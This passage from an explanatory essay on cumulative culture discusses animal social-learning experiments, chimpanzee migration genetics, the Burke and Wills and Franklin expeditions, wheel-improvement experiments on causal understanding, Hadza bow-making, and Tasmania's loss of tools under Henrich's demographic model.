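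The Chimfunshi results may also help explain why the trained females in the earlier experiment had so little effect. Each group in Dean's experiment had only 24 hours with its demonstrator. At Chimfunshi, 13 of the 14 learners first succeeded after more than 24 hours of sessions, so a study that stopped at 24 hours would have found only one learner. Most of the chimpanzees had not learned even after 78 hours. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different boxes.

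Defenders of the zone of latent solutions can still reply that the learners may have picked up only that balls and drawers go together, and worked out the movements for themselves. Van Leeuwen and colleagues accept that their experiment can't rule this out, since it offered only one way of opening the box. An experiment with two equally good methods would show whether learners adopt the one they have seen.

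Bumblebees have passed a similar test. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab and reach sugar solution. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to the closed boxes for three hours a day over 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The test lasted longer than most of the bees' working lives, since an earlier study found that they forage for about eight days on average. The researchers could train demonstrators only by putting a temporary reward under the blue tab. Five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence after foraging beside a demonstrator for at most 13.3 hours, without getting a reward for the first step.

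All five successful bees had been paired with demonstrators that squeezed between the tabs in one continuous movement. The five bees whose demonstrators pushed the tabs separately all failed. An observer that followed a squeezing bee closely enough also squeezed through, so it may have learned the movement by doing it, without imitating anything. This possibility matters more to Tennie's argument than how clever bees are, because it would mean that a skill individuals seem unable to invent can spread without imitation.

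In both 2024 experiments, however, the animals took up a skill that people had designed and taught to one of them, and nobody tested whether they would improve it. In an experiment that Bridges and colleagues describe, pairs of homing pigeons flew home repeatedly while the experimenters replaced one bird at a time. These changing pairs found efficient routes faster than fixed pairs or single birds did. Here the route did improve from one generation of pairs to the next, but a single pigeon could in principle have found it.

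### Tracing techniques through chimpanzee migration

In *Population connectivity shapes the distribution and complexity of chimpanzee cumulative culture*, Gunasekaram, Battiston and colleagues (2024) looked for accumulation in techniques that chimpanzees had invented themselves. Sticks and stems rot, leaving little record of how these techniques developed. But female chimpanzees usually move to a new community when they mature, and they can bring techniques as well as genes. Genetic links between communities therefore indicate where techniques could have spread.

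The study used genetic data from 240 chimpanzees at 35 sites, covering all four subspecies. According to Scientific American's *Chimps Share Knowledge like Humans Do, Spurring Innovation*, the researchers used shared segments of DNA to reconstruct 5,000 years of ancestry, and rare genetic variants to trace links back 15,000 years. They compared these links with the distribution of 15 foraging behaviours that require no tool, one tool, or several tools in sequence. The University of Zurich's *"Genetic Time Machine" Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* describes a sequence from the Congo region. A chimpanzee digs a tunnel to an underground termite nest with a strong stick, then pulls a plant stem through its teeth to make a brush-tipped probe, and fishes for termites with it.

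Chimpanzee techniques that use several tools showed a clear relation to past migration, while behaviours without tools showed none. This would be expected if chimpanzees often reinvent simple behaviours but rarely complex ones. Sites with a complex technique also tended to have old genetic links to sites with simpler versions of it, which suggests that chimpanzees built the complex version by adding to the simple one.

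Related communities might also share habits because they share inherited tendencies or similar surroundings. If that explained everything, the simplest behaviours would probably have followed the genetic links too. A similar habitat could still matter more for a specialised technique, such as reaching termites deep underground. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* cautions more broadly that researchers studying wild animals infer the cumulative history and have not documented it as it happened.

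### Why animal cultures stop

Results like these have made it harder to claim that only humans have cumulative culture. Thornton and Mesoudi reject that claim outright in *Untenable propositions and alternative avenues*. The claim is still much easier to defend under the strict definition, which requires know-how that no individual could have worked out in a lifetime. Chimpanzees that fail to work something out in three months, or even 11, might still do so over a lifetime.

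Morgan and Feldman instead attribute the difference to what they call open-endedness. They compare human culture with animal cultures and with two other ways parents influence offspring without changing their genes: epigenetic inheritance, which passes on chemical changes that affect how genes work, and parental effects, such as how a mother's condition affects her young. All of these can accumulate changes, but Morgan says in a SciTechDaily account of the work that the others run into constraints that halt them, whereas human culture "never has to stop". Humpback whale songs grow more complex over time, as Arizona State University's *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) notes, but they remain songs. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* adds that animal cultures affect a few activities, such as courtship and feeding, while human cultures keep extending to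 new ones. Before Morgan and Feldman's paper, *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) had already treated human culture as an open-ended evolutionary system.

The claim about range is fairly easy to check, because researchers can count the activities in which a species has traditions. Showing that a culture has stopped improving is harder, because chimpanzee techniques could still be improving too slowly for a few decades of fieldwork to reveal. Morgan told Scientific American that the migration study was the best evidence yet that wild chimpanzee traditions have evolved cumulatively. This is consistent with his view that animals can accumulate know-how up to some limit.

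What sets the limit is still unclear. Gunasekaram and colleagues suggest that chimpanzee communities have too few links with one another, and that culture took off in the human line when people began to move more between groups. Migliano and Vinicius (2022), in *The origins of human cumulative culture*, had made a similar proposal based on hunter-gatherers who often move between camps and live with many non-relatives. This is the collective brain account applied to human origins. On this view, human skills for teaching and accurate copying evolved because people already lived in such networks.

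Connections alone can't be enough, since many chimpanzees at Chimfunshi watched a skilled companion dozens of times without learning anything they could use. But a shortage of connections matters more when learning is slow. If animals need at least 30 hours of opportunities to watch a technique before they learn it, one immigrant female who knows it may die before anyone else learns it.

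## Explorers who died where local people lived: Burke and Wills, and Franklin

The chimpanzees at Chimfunshi tried for months to work their box and failed until a trained companion showed them how. Human adults might do better without a teacher, but no one could ethically leave people in a strange desert to find out. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that history has already run this test many times, and they call it "the lost European explorer experiment". Their argument goes as follows:

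1. The explorers were capable adults with every reason to stay alive.
2. Local people were living in the same place.
3. The explorers died or suffered terribly, although they had time to learn.
4. So what they lacked was the local people's inherited know-how.

The argument opposes the view of the psychologists John Tooby, Leda Cosmides and Steven Pinker that people could settle almost anywhere because they can reason about causes and improvise tools, traps and poisons as they go. If that ability were enough, a clever crew with a year or two to think should be able to feed itself wherever foragers do. The two best-known cases, Burke and Wills and Franklin, are more complicated than the stronger, popular versions of the argument suggest. In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) of Henrich's book, for example, the explorers starve "in the middle of endless plenty".

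### Burke and Wills on Cooper Creek

The Victorian Exploring Expedition left Melbourne in 1860 with 25 men, 70 animals and about 21 tonnes of stores, according to *More like a picnic party* (Phoenix, 2017), a doctoral thesis based partly on walking the route. Its leader, Robert O'Hara Burke, left most of them at camps along the way. From Cooper Creek, in the desert interior, he dashed for the north coast with the navigator William John Wills, John King and Charley Gray. They took six camels, a horse and about 330 kilograms of supplies, mainly flour, dried meat and salt pork, according to the Burke & Wills Web, an online archive of expedition records. The 3,500-kilometre round trip took 127 days, and Gray died on the way back.

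The other three reached the depot on the evening of 21 April 1861 with two camels and a pound and a half of dried meat. King recalled in *Narrative of John King* that the men at the depot had buried some food and left that same day. Burke, Wills and King were too weak to follow them. They headed instead for a cattle station near Mount Hopeless in South Australia, but twice had to turn back to the creek.

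On 7 May the Yandruwandha people, who lived along the creek, gave Burke and Wills fish and cakes until the two men could eat no more. The cakes were made of nardoo, a small fern with clover-like leaves that grows on mudflats after rain. Its hard spore cases, up to five millimetres long, remain on the ground after the mud dries. The explorers wanted to gather nardoo themselves but couldn't make their hosts understand when they asked about it. On 10 May, Wills wrote in *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide* that he had searched around the camp without finding "a single tree of it". King spotted the plant by chance on 17 May.

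Living on nardoo was harder than finding it. Philip Clarke, who studies Aboriginal knowledge of plants, describes how it was pounded in a chapter of the Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023). A practised worker dropped a few grains at a time from one hand onto a flat stone and crushed them with a single blow from the other, at a speed that surprised a European observer. The work was tedious even for experts. Neighbouring Diyari women had a lament for times of drought that meant "always pounding" in their language. King and Burke pounded so slowly that at first they had to make up half of each meal with flour.

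Relations with the Yandruwandha soon became difficult. While Wills was away, Burke fired over the head of a man who had taken an oilcloth. When a large group came that night with nets of cooked fish, Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot. King said Burke feared the Yandruwandha would always be at the camp if he were too friendly. Meanwhile, Wills stayed with the Yandruwandha and ate well, but in early June they signed to him to leave and moved on. By 20 June the three men had only nardoo to eat, which Wills estimated at four to five pounds a day between them. About a week later, Burke and King went to look for the Yandruwandha, leaving Wills with some food, water and firewood. Burke died on the way, and King found Wills dead when he returned.

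### Poison or hunger

The best-known explanation is that the men poisoned themselves with nardoo, which contains thiaminase, an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1 (thiamine). A lack of this vitamin can cause beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. The National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills* says that the explorers died of malnutrition hastened by beriberi from eating nardoo, whereas the Yandruwandha prepared the plant in a way that got rid of the enzyme.

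This account goes back largely to two biochemists, John Earl and Barry McCleary, who published it in 1994. According to Phoenix, they reasoned that heat does little to the enzyme but dilution with water quickly weakens it. They believed that the Yandruwandha ground nardoo with water into a thin paste, while the explorers ground and cooked it like European grain. Bergin had reached the same diagnosis in 1982, but in his version the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it, and the explorers ate it as raw porridge.

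Witness accounts suggest that the Yandruwandha ate nardoo both cooked and raw. Alfred Howitt, who led the relief party, wrote that the women baked it in cakes. Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of Yandruwandha, described pouring water on the crushed nardoo and spooning it up with a mussel shell. Wills's hosts served him cake and then a bowl of raw paste at one meal. Reviewers also still disagree about what cooking does to nardoo. The medical review *Wernicke's encephalopathy* states that the enzyme in nardoo can withstand high temperatures, and treats the idea that the explorers soaked it too briefly as speculation. *Biological Properties of Vitamins of the B-Complex, Part 1* includes nardoo among the foods that cooking makes safe.

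The symptoms only partly fit beriberi. King had lasting nerve damage, which Philip Clarke attributes to prolonged thiamine deficiency, and Phoenix accepts that all three men were deficient. But severe deficiency often causes paranoia and confusion, and Wills was still lucid enough in his last journal entry to joke about Mr Micawber. Phoenix concludes that nardoo may have contributed to the deaths, but that the evidence doesn't show it caused them.

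Hunger alone may explain their deaths. In 1985 a government chemist analysed a small sample of nardoo, found 128 kilocalories per 100 grams, and estimated that each man needed about 2.2 kilograms a day. By Wills's figures, each was getting 0.6 to 0.75 kilograms, or less than 1,000 kilocalories. They were also cold, because a fire had destroyed most of their belongings, and Wills noticed that the nardoo passed through him almost unchanged. One small sample can't establish nardoo's exact energy content, but the estimate would have to be badly wrong for the men to have been getting enough food.

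Another famous diagnosis was similarly challenged. Xavier Mertz died on an Antarctic sledge journey in January 1913, and in 1969 two researchers proposed that he had vitamin A poisoning from eating the livers of the expedition's dogs. *Mawson and Mertz* describes a 2005 re-evaluation, which suggested that he died of ordinary starvation.

If Earl and McCleary are right, the Yandruwandha had a technique that protected them whether or not they knew why it worked. Even if they are wrong, the explorers lacked more ordinary know-how. The explorers pounded nardoo too slowly to feed themselves, and they couldn't catch the fish in the creek, according to a later version of King's story on the Burke & Wills Web. Local people stretched finely woven nets across the waterholes overnight. The explorers had some fish-hooks, but on 2 May they traded some of them for a meal.

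### How King survived

After burying Wills in the sand, King followed footprints to the Yandruwandha's camp. They fed him, but after four days they gestured for him to leave. King pretended not to understand and followed them to their next camp, where he shot crows for them. He also washed a sore on a woman's arm and treated it with silver nitrate. From then on, she and her husband brought him nardoo every night and morning. Howitt's party found him on 15 September.

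King survived on Cooper Creek by eating food that local people had caught and pounded, and he offered in return a gun and some basic medicine from his own society. His survival shows how valuable their know-how was, and that a group's know-how can keep alive a person who has hardly any of it.

Two other members of the expedition are better evidence that a European could learn. Trooper Lyons and a saddler named McPherson got lost while carrying dispatches to Burke. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, left them in the care of local people and went for help. The two men lived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day. When Dick returned with the expedition's doctor, McPherson was searching the ground for nardoo and Lyons was baking it into cakes.

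### Franklin and the Netsilik

Sir John Franklin sailed in 1845 with two ships and food for three years to look for the Northwest Passage, the sea route around the north of America. Ice trapped the ships for two winters near King William Island, in a region where Inuit had been raising children for at least 700 years. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all 129 people on the expedition died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, as Boyd recounts in *Culture*.

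Boyd and colleagues describe what the island's Netsilik Inuit and their neighbours had to know. Average temperatures in winter months are between −25 and −35 °C. People made their warmest clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness, and sewed them with sinew. Women kept boots watertight by using a double stitch and a bone needle that made holes narrower than the thread. A snow house had an entrance tunnel lower than the main room and a lining of skins hung clear of the walls, so the air inside could reach 10 to 20 °C without melting the snow. There was no firewood, so people burned seal fat in stone lamps with moss wicks.

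To get the fat, they had to catch seals, which breathe in winter through holes they keep open in the ice. A hunter needed ice with snow on it, or the seals would hear his footsteps. He opened a hole, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt its shape with a curved piece of antler so he could plan his thrust. Then he covered most of the hole with snow, hung a bit of down over the gap and stood motionless, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. His harpoon had a detachable head on a line, so he could hold the seal until it tired.

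These skills depend on one another. A hunter can't wait at a seal hole without the right clothes, and without seals there is no fat for the lamp that melts ice for drinking water. The skills are especially hard to reinvent because someone who has worked out only one may still die.

The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. Boyd and colleagues stress that he sought out the Netsilik to learn from them. They taught him to drive dogs, catch seals and dress in skins. His expedition survived and was the first to get all the way through the passage. The comparison with Franklin is imperfect, because Amundsen had only a handful of men to feed and started learning before he was in trouble.

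### Where the argument is weak

Boyd and colleagues describe this habitat as unproductive even by Arctic standards and inhabited by small groups, but they also call the island rich in animals. These descriptions can both be true for a few families spread over the ice. But 129 sailors together on one stretch of coast might still have starved, even if they had known every Netsilik technique. The size of the party can't explain the deaths at Cooper Creek, because about 200 Yandruwandha camped within 400 metres of the expedition's depot and three more people would have made little difference.

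Food at Cooper Creek was not always plentiful. In his 1874 lecture *Australia, and the Burke and Wills Expedition*, Howitt said that the creek abounded with fish and waterfowl, but that the country looked half dead in a drought. Phoenix points out that even in a good season like 1861, the Yandruwandha relied on nardoo, a poor food that takes a lot of work. The difficulty of living there helps Henrich's case, because people need more know-how to live in a hard country than in an easy one.

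The explorers were also not at their best when they had to find their own food. Burke had little experience of the bush, and he and his companions were worn out when they reached the depot. About seven weeks passed between their first big meal of nardoo and Wills's last diary entry, and they spent part of that time trying to leave. Franklin's men had two years in the ice, but with food on board they had no urgent need to hunt, and by the time they did they were probably weak. Illness can count for or against the argument, depending on its cause. Scurvy counts for it, because it was partly a result of not eating fresh meat as the Inuit did. Boyd and colleagues also mention possible lead poisoning from tinned food, which would have harmed the men however much they knew about hunting seals.

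Bad luck and bad decisions could also have killed people who had plenty of know-how. If the depot party had stayed one more day, Burke and Wills would probably have survived even if they had learned nothing about nardoo. Burke's hostility also harmed them, though Phoenix rejects the common view that he would never accept Aboriginal help. At least 15 Aboriginal men guided the expedition on earlier stages, and Burke tried to hire Yandruwandha guides for the journey north, but they refused.

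The biggest weakness of this evidence is how the cases were chosen. Boyd and colleagues say that the experiment has happened many times, but they don't count how many parties lived and how many died. Lost expeditions become famous because they end badly. Howitt's party of 12 is far less well known. It stayed largely healthy on the same creek a few months later, with two Aboriginal guides, a mild season and plenty of wild greens.

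Alexander Selkirk, the Scottish sailor who helped inspire *Robinson Crusoe*, survived alone for more than four years on an uninhabited Pacific island from 1704. Boyd and colleagues write that none of us is nearly smart enough to acquire all the information needed to survive "in any single habitat". Selkirk's survival is evidence against a claim that broad, but it does little to weaken the claim about the Arctic. His island had a mild climate and goats that earlier visitors had brought, and he had a gun, a hatchet and a sailor's know-how. Mertz's companion Douglas Mawson also survived alone, for the last month of their sledge journey, but he is a less useful example because he was returning to a stocked base, not trying to live off the land.

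A fair sample would start from a list of every party that lost contact or ran out of supplies in some period, whether or not anyone survived. For each one, researchers would record its size, health, equipment and previous experience, the season, and the time between running short and rescue or death. They would also need to know whether survivors had found their own food, lived on what they carried, or eaten food that local people gave them. Deaths among local people in the same season would show how hard the place was for experts. Foragers stranded outside their own country would be especially useful to include. If survival depends on local know-how, they should do clearly worse there than at home. But they might still do better than Europeans, since Philip Clarke says that Aboriginal guides had general bush skills they could use across the continent.

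### Not enough, or not important?

Boyd and colleagues conclude that superior thinking ability *alone* can't explain how people adapt to so many places. Despite the objections, the two expeditions support this fairly well for the Arctic and the Australian desert. Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker could accept much of this modest conclusion, because they also count learning from others among the abilities that set humans apart.

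Henrich sometimes goes further, as in a remark quoted by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR that intelligence "isn't the whole story, or the most important part of the story". The deaths of the lost explorers can't establish this, because they don't let us compare people of greater and lesser intelligence. The explorers differed from the Netsilik and the Yandruwandha in what they knew, but they all had human brains. Amundsen needed intelligence to learn in two winters what the Netsilik had built up over centuries. To measure how much intelligence contributes, researchers would have to follow newcomers of differing ability who learned from the same teachers, and see how well ability predicted who could feed themselves.

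## Can a technique improve without being understood? The wheel experiment

The lost explorers died because they lacked local know-how, but their deaths don't explain how local people acquired it. One answer is that they worked it out. According to Arizona State University's *Can technology improve even though people don't understand what they are doing?* (2019), people are better than other animals at reasoning about causes, and most scholars think this is why humans can invent useful tools. Tooby, Cosmides and Pinker, who hold a version of this view, call the human way of life a "cognitive niche".

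Boyd, Richerson and Henrich propose a "cultural niche" instead, in which people depend on cumulative culture. The parts of a bow, for example, all affect one another. A change to the string that makes the arrow faster may also make the bow vibrate more, so it is hard to predict whether the change is worth making. But hunters don't have to predict it if they copy whoever's bow shoots best. Lucky variations will then spread, and after enough generations the bow could be excellent without anyone knowing why.

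### Cassava

A technique that works although its users don't know why is causally opaque. Henrich's example is the preparation of bitter cassava, or manioc, a starchy root that contains cyanide. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that long soaking and toasting make the root edible, but that amounts of cyanide too small to taste do serious harm in the long run. A cook who skips some of the work will notice nothing wrong with the meal. She might reasonably conclude that the extra steps are pointless, and slowly poison her family. She does better to copy her elders than to trust her own experience. (Nardoo may be a similar case, if the Yandruwandha's way of preparing it really did protect them.)

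Cassava processing is better evidence that copying can preserve a technique its users don't understand than that copying can create one. Selective copying works only if people can see who is doing well, and the harm from badly prepared cassava appears long after people eat it. To watch a technique improve, researchers needed one with immediate results.

### Four weights on a wheel

Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published the wheel experiment in 2019. Students in Lille had to make a wheel roll down a one-metre track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could sit at any of 12 positions, which gives 20,736 possible settings.

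Two properties of the wheel determine its speed, according to the French research organisation CNRS's announcement of the results. One is the moment of inertia, or how strongly the wheel resists being made to spin. Each weight adds its mass times the square of its distance from the axle. The positions ran from 6.5 to about 37 centimetres out, so moving a weight from the innermost to the outermost multiplied its contribution by about 33. The other property is the position of the centre of mass. If this starts above the axle and towards the downhill side, it falls as the wheel turns, and the wheel accelerates faster at first. But a weight has to be further out to shift the centre of mass, and that adds inertia. The best wheel therefore has most of its weights near the axle and the top one somewhat further out.

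The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five attempts, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two settings and the speeds they produced. Afterwards, the students predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The wheels differed in moment of inertia in five pairs and in centre of mass in the other five.

Between the first student in a chain and the fifth, the average speed on the last attempt rose from 123.6 to 145.7 metres per hour, out of a possible 154 or so. The average test score went from 4.6 to 4.5 out of ten, where guessing would give 3.3. So the later students had faster wheels but were no better at predicting what makes a wheel fast.

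The students scored above chance on understanding from the start, and they didn't choose settings at random. Their wheels tended to be balanced or to have the centre of mass above the axle on the downhill side, where it helps. Derex's team accept that these intuitions certainly sped up the improvement. They found that the wheel improved without *growing* understanding, though this is slightly uncertain because their estimate allows for a gain in understanding of up to a quarter of a point per generation.

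### Inheriting a theory

In another 14 chains, each student also wrote a short theory for the next student. The wheels improved at about the same rate as before. Of the 56 theories passed on, only six covered both inertia and centre of mass, and 18 covered neither. Students who received a theory about inertia mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better on the test questions about inertia but worse on those about centre of mass, and a theory about centre of mass had the reverse effect. This was probably because the students saw only one kind of wheel. Students who had no theory but happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their understanding.

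In *Social learning preserves both useful and useless theories by canalizing learners' exploration*, Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) then gave 160 people a theory that was correct, half right or misleading, and gave 40 others none. After five attempts, none of the 40 had reached the correct theory, while 45% of the people who had been given it wrote it down at the end. Of the people given the misleading theory, 30% repeated it, though nobody in the group without a theory came up with it. People with a theory tried fewer kinds of wheel, but no fewer different wheels. On a final attempt for triple pay, the correct theory helped somewhat, and the misleading one did no detectable harm.

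These results complicate the contrast between copying and understanding, because understanding can itself be inherited know-how. Hardly anyone could work out the correct theory in five attempts, but many could use it once someone had told them.

### Did understanding really stay flat?

The psychologist François Osiurak and his colleagues in Lyon thought the original test was faulty because it let students answer that there was "no difference" between two wheels, which was never correct. *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel* explains that students who assumed the three answers were equally common would have wasted about a third of their choices. The team rebuilt the wheel, wrote new tests with 24 questions and no such option, and added a control group who never worked with the wheel. *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (Osiurak,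 Lasserre and colleagues, 2021) reports that understanding now rose along with the wheel's speed.

The always-wrong answer would have shrunk a gain in understanding without turning it into a loss. But with only 14 students at each place in the chain, a smaller gain would have been easy to miss.

Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) ran a third version with 90 people in Gothenburg, reported in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They tested participants on pictures of pairs of wheels and also graded their written theories from 0 to 4. The theories improved over the first four generations, and better theories tended to accompany faster wheels. Test scores were related to neither the quality of the theories nor the speed of the wheels. They conclude that the test measures the wrong thing, because participants had practised building wheels,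 not comparing pictures of them.

That is a fair criticism, but the Gothenburg measure has a weakness too. Every participant except the first in each chain had read the previous person's theory, so someone could have written a good theory by copying a good one. Effort probably also affected the grades, since the theories got worse in the fifth generation, whose members knew that nobody would read them.

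Even if understanding rises with the wheel's speed, it may be a result of the improvement and not its cause, because someone who inherits an almost perfect wheel can learn from it what a fast wheel looks like. To find out what reasoning contributes, researchers have to vary how useful it can be.

### Taking reasoning away

*The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology* (Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, 2026) reports an online experiment with 900 people in chains of five. Some adjusted the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others adjusted four sliders without knowing that these represented a wheel, and each setting paid the same as the corresponding wheel. A third group had the same sliders, but with the payments shuffled among the settings, so there was no pattern to understand. Each attempt could earn up to 40 pence. The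 table shows the average rise in earnings per attempt from one generation to the next.

| Task | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated wheel | 1.23p | 0.74p |
| Sliders, same payments as the wheel | 1.61p | 1.01p |
| Sliders, shuffled payments | 1.29p | 0.97p |

Earnings rose in all three groups. When payments were shuffled, people could improve only by trying settings at random and keeping those that happened to pay better. This is the clearest evidence so far that copying and selection can improve a solution without people understanding it.

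Reasoning still helped. In the first experiment, people with sliders earned about 11 pence more per attempt when there was a pattern to find. Much of this advantage was a head start, because people like symmetrical arrangements and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. The second experiment removed the head start by making one weight twice as heavy as the others and paying for the *slowest* wheel that still reached the bottom. The advantage fell to about 3.9 pence, roughly what four generations of copying added when the payments were shuffled. Most of this smaller advantage came from the first three generations. After that, the best settings were close to ones where the wheel wouldn't roll, and a rough idea of what makes a wheel slow no longer helped much.

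Knowing that the task involved a wheel didn't affect people's earnings, although it pointed their first attempts in a useful direction. This matters for Osiurak's argument, because "technical reasoning", a skill for thinking about physical objects, is central to it. Heyes, in *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, had already asked whether this is a special way of thinking or just ordinary reasoning applied to tools. Ordinary reasoning seems to be enough for adjusting a wheel. Heyes also points out that the evidence for technical reasoning comes from people in Western societies today, who may not be typical of people in other societies or of our Stone Age ancestors.

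A more general objection to all these experiments is that a wheel with four weights is easy to improve by luck. A tool with ten adjustable parts and 12 positions for each would have about 62 billion settings. If an improvement required three parts to change together in exactly one way, random changes to those three would find it on average once in 1,728 tries. Derex's team describe their simple wheel as a cautious choice, because people who can't understand two variables are unlikely to understand the many variables of a bow. This is right about understanding, but a simple wheel also has fewer settings to search. The experiments show that blind changes plus copying can improve a design when helpful changes are fairly common, but we don't know how common they are in real tools.

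### What Hadza bow makers know

Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied people who depend on a real tool. The Hadza, foragers in northern Tanzania, hunt with bows they make themselves. Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021) defines the causal knowledge the researchers were studying as the ability to predict what a deliberate change will do. Harris and Wood lived and worked with Hadza hunters for several months and asked them how changes to a bow would affect it. The researchers compared the hunters' answers with the results of engineering research.

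The hunters only partly understood their bows and arrows. GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology* reports that they became better bow makers as they aged, but older men had no more causal knowledge than younger ones. The researchers also found no sign that men with more causal knowledge made better bows. In Space War's version of the report, Harris says that complete understanding isn't necessary, but that hunters were more likely to understand some key aspects of their bows and arrows.

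The finding fits the cultural niche well, with two reservations. First, interviews capture only what a man can put into words, and an experienced bow maker may have a feel for wood that he can't explain. Second, the men who keep a design going are not the people who developed it. Whoever first improved the bow may have understood why the change worked but passed on the bow without the explanation.

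### Where new versions come from

People can only copy versions that somebody has already made, and their ideas about causes affect how varied those versions are. In *Cognitive appeal promotes the persistence of inefficient solutions and hinders cumulative cultural evolution* (2026), Saral, Singh and colleagues asked 480 people to feed nine plants on a screen with coloured nutrients costing 2, 6 or 10 points a dose. The best solution was to give each plant one dose of the cheapest nutrient. When all the plants were grey, scores rose by about 17 points per generation. When the plants were coloured, many people matched nutrients to plants by colour, which cost about five times as much as the best solution, and scores did not rise significantly.

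These people chose to copy the highest scorer of three 78% of the time, but they had less to choose from because so many of them had the same wrong idea. Random variation also hid the mistake. It could put the yield of nine plants anywhere between 540 and 900 points, while giving up colour-matching for the best solution saved only about 70. The people with grey plants faced the same random variation and still improved, so the main problem was probably the lack of variety.

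Reasoning is hardest to replace when no working design exists yet. *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* (2015), based on a basket-making experiment, argues that people could plan and build their first baskets because they could predict the effects of their actions. A random change to a pile of materials would seldom produce a basket. Saral and colleagues' wheel and slider tasks don't test this, because they all start from an existing design.

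Understanding also matters when circumstances change. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* points out that someone who doesn't know why a technique works may not be able to adapt it when the usual materials run out. In a fishing game described in *Environmental variability shapes the representational format of cultural learning* (2025), chains of players in a stable setting mostly told their successors which bait to use. Where the bait's effects kept changing, players came to tell their successors which fish to aim for, information that remained useful. But only the chains in the stable setting improved over six generations.

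Teachers can also leave room for new versions of a technique. *Socially guided individual learning mitigates the double-edged sword of pedagogy* (2026) compares passing on a finished solution with passing on a rule of thumb. Two people who follow the same rule may produce very different results, which gives later learners more to choose from.

Copying can therefore replace much of the reasoning needed to refine an existing design, as long as small changes often help and people can quickly see the results. It replaces less of the reasoning needed to make a first version, change several parts at once or cope with new conditions. Even for these tasks, the reasoning doesn't have to be correct. A hunter with a mistaken theory of bows may still make a change worth copying, provided other hunters don't all share the same mistake.

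## Tasmania: why a small population might lose tools

In the wheel experiments, people improved a design by copying whoever had done best. The same process can make technology worse if there are too few learners for anyone to match the best demonstrator often enough. Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that this could explain why the people of Tasmania had the simplest technology of any society known in recent times.

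### What people stopped making

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, probably by walking from mainland Australia. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the rising sea flooded the land between them, forming a strait that is now 200 kilometres wide. In Henrich's account, the Tasmanians then had no contact with anyone else until Europeans arrived. By then their whole toolkit had about 24 items. Men hunted and fought with rocks, throwing clubs and one-piece spears. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all the same tools and hundreds of others, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, sewn bark canoes, and nets for birds, fish and wallabies.

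Bone tools are the clearest evidence that Tasmanians once had more tools. They were making them at least 18,000 years ago. At the Rocky Cape site, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every one 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools. European observers tried to record everything Tasmanians made, and none mentioned a bone tool.

Fish bones show a similar decline, becoming rarer by 5,000 years ago and disappearing about 3,800 years ago. The archaeologist Rhys Jones estimated that fish once supplied about 21% of the meat people ate, three times as much as wallabies did. When Europeans offered them fish, Tasmanians refused it with disgust. Henrich suspects that anyone who grows up without seeing people eat cold, slimy animals will find the idea revolting. Tasmanians liked the Europeans' bread but would not eat it with butter.

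The evidence for other losses is indirect. Tasmanians slung wallaby skins over their shoulders and rubbed grease or ochre on bare skin, while people in southern Australia wore snug possum-skin cloaks. The main evidence that Tasmanians once dressed more warmly is that some of the lost bone tools were probably used to make clothes. Henrich says only that Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed" nets, fishhooks, barbed spears, spear-throwers, boomerangs and tools with handles. Some of these may have been invented on the mainland after the sea had risen, in which case Tasmanians never had them.

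Tasmanian stone tools, however, improved. They became smaller and finer, and people made them from stone from further away. So a good explanation has to allow for some skills improving while others died out on the same island.

### How the model works

Henrich imagines a group of people who all try to copy the single most skilled person in the previous generation. Their results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. Most learners fall well short of the demonstrator, and a lucky few do better. The model uses these quantities:

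- *z* is one person's skill, on any convenient scale, such as how straight their arrows are.
- *N* is the number of learners.
- α (alpha) is how far the peak of the curve lies below the demonstrator's skill. It is large for skills that are hard to copy, so a large α means low transmission fidelity.
- β (beta) is the spread of the curve, which corresponds to transmission variance.

The average of a Gumbel distribution lies 0.577β above its peak (0.577 is Euler's constant) because of the long upper tail. The change in average skill from one generation to the next then has two parts.

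The first part is the gain from copying the best person instead of an average one. Far out in the upper tail of the curve, the share of people above a given level shrinks by a factor of about 2.72 for every β further up, so a population 2.72 times as large has a best person who is, on average, one β better. The natural logarithm of *N*, written ln *N*, is the number of times one has to multiply 1 by about 2.72 to reach *N*. The best of *N* people is therefore on average β ln *N* above the mean.

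The second part is a loss from imperfect copying. Results peak α below the demonstrator, so their average is α − 0.577β below. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

Change in average *z* = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

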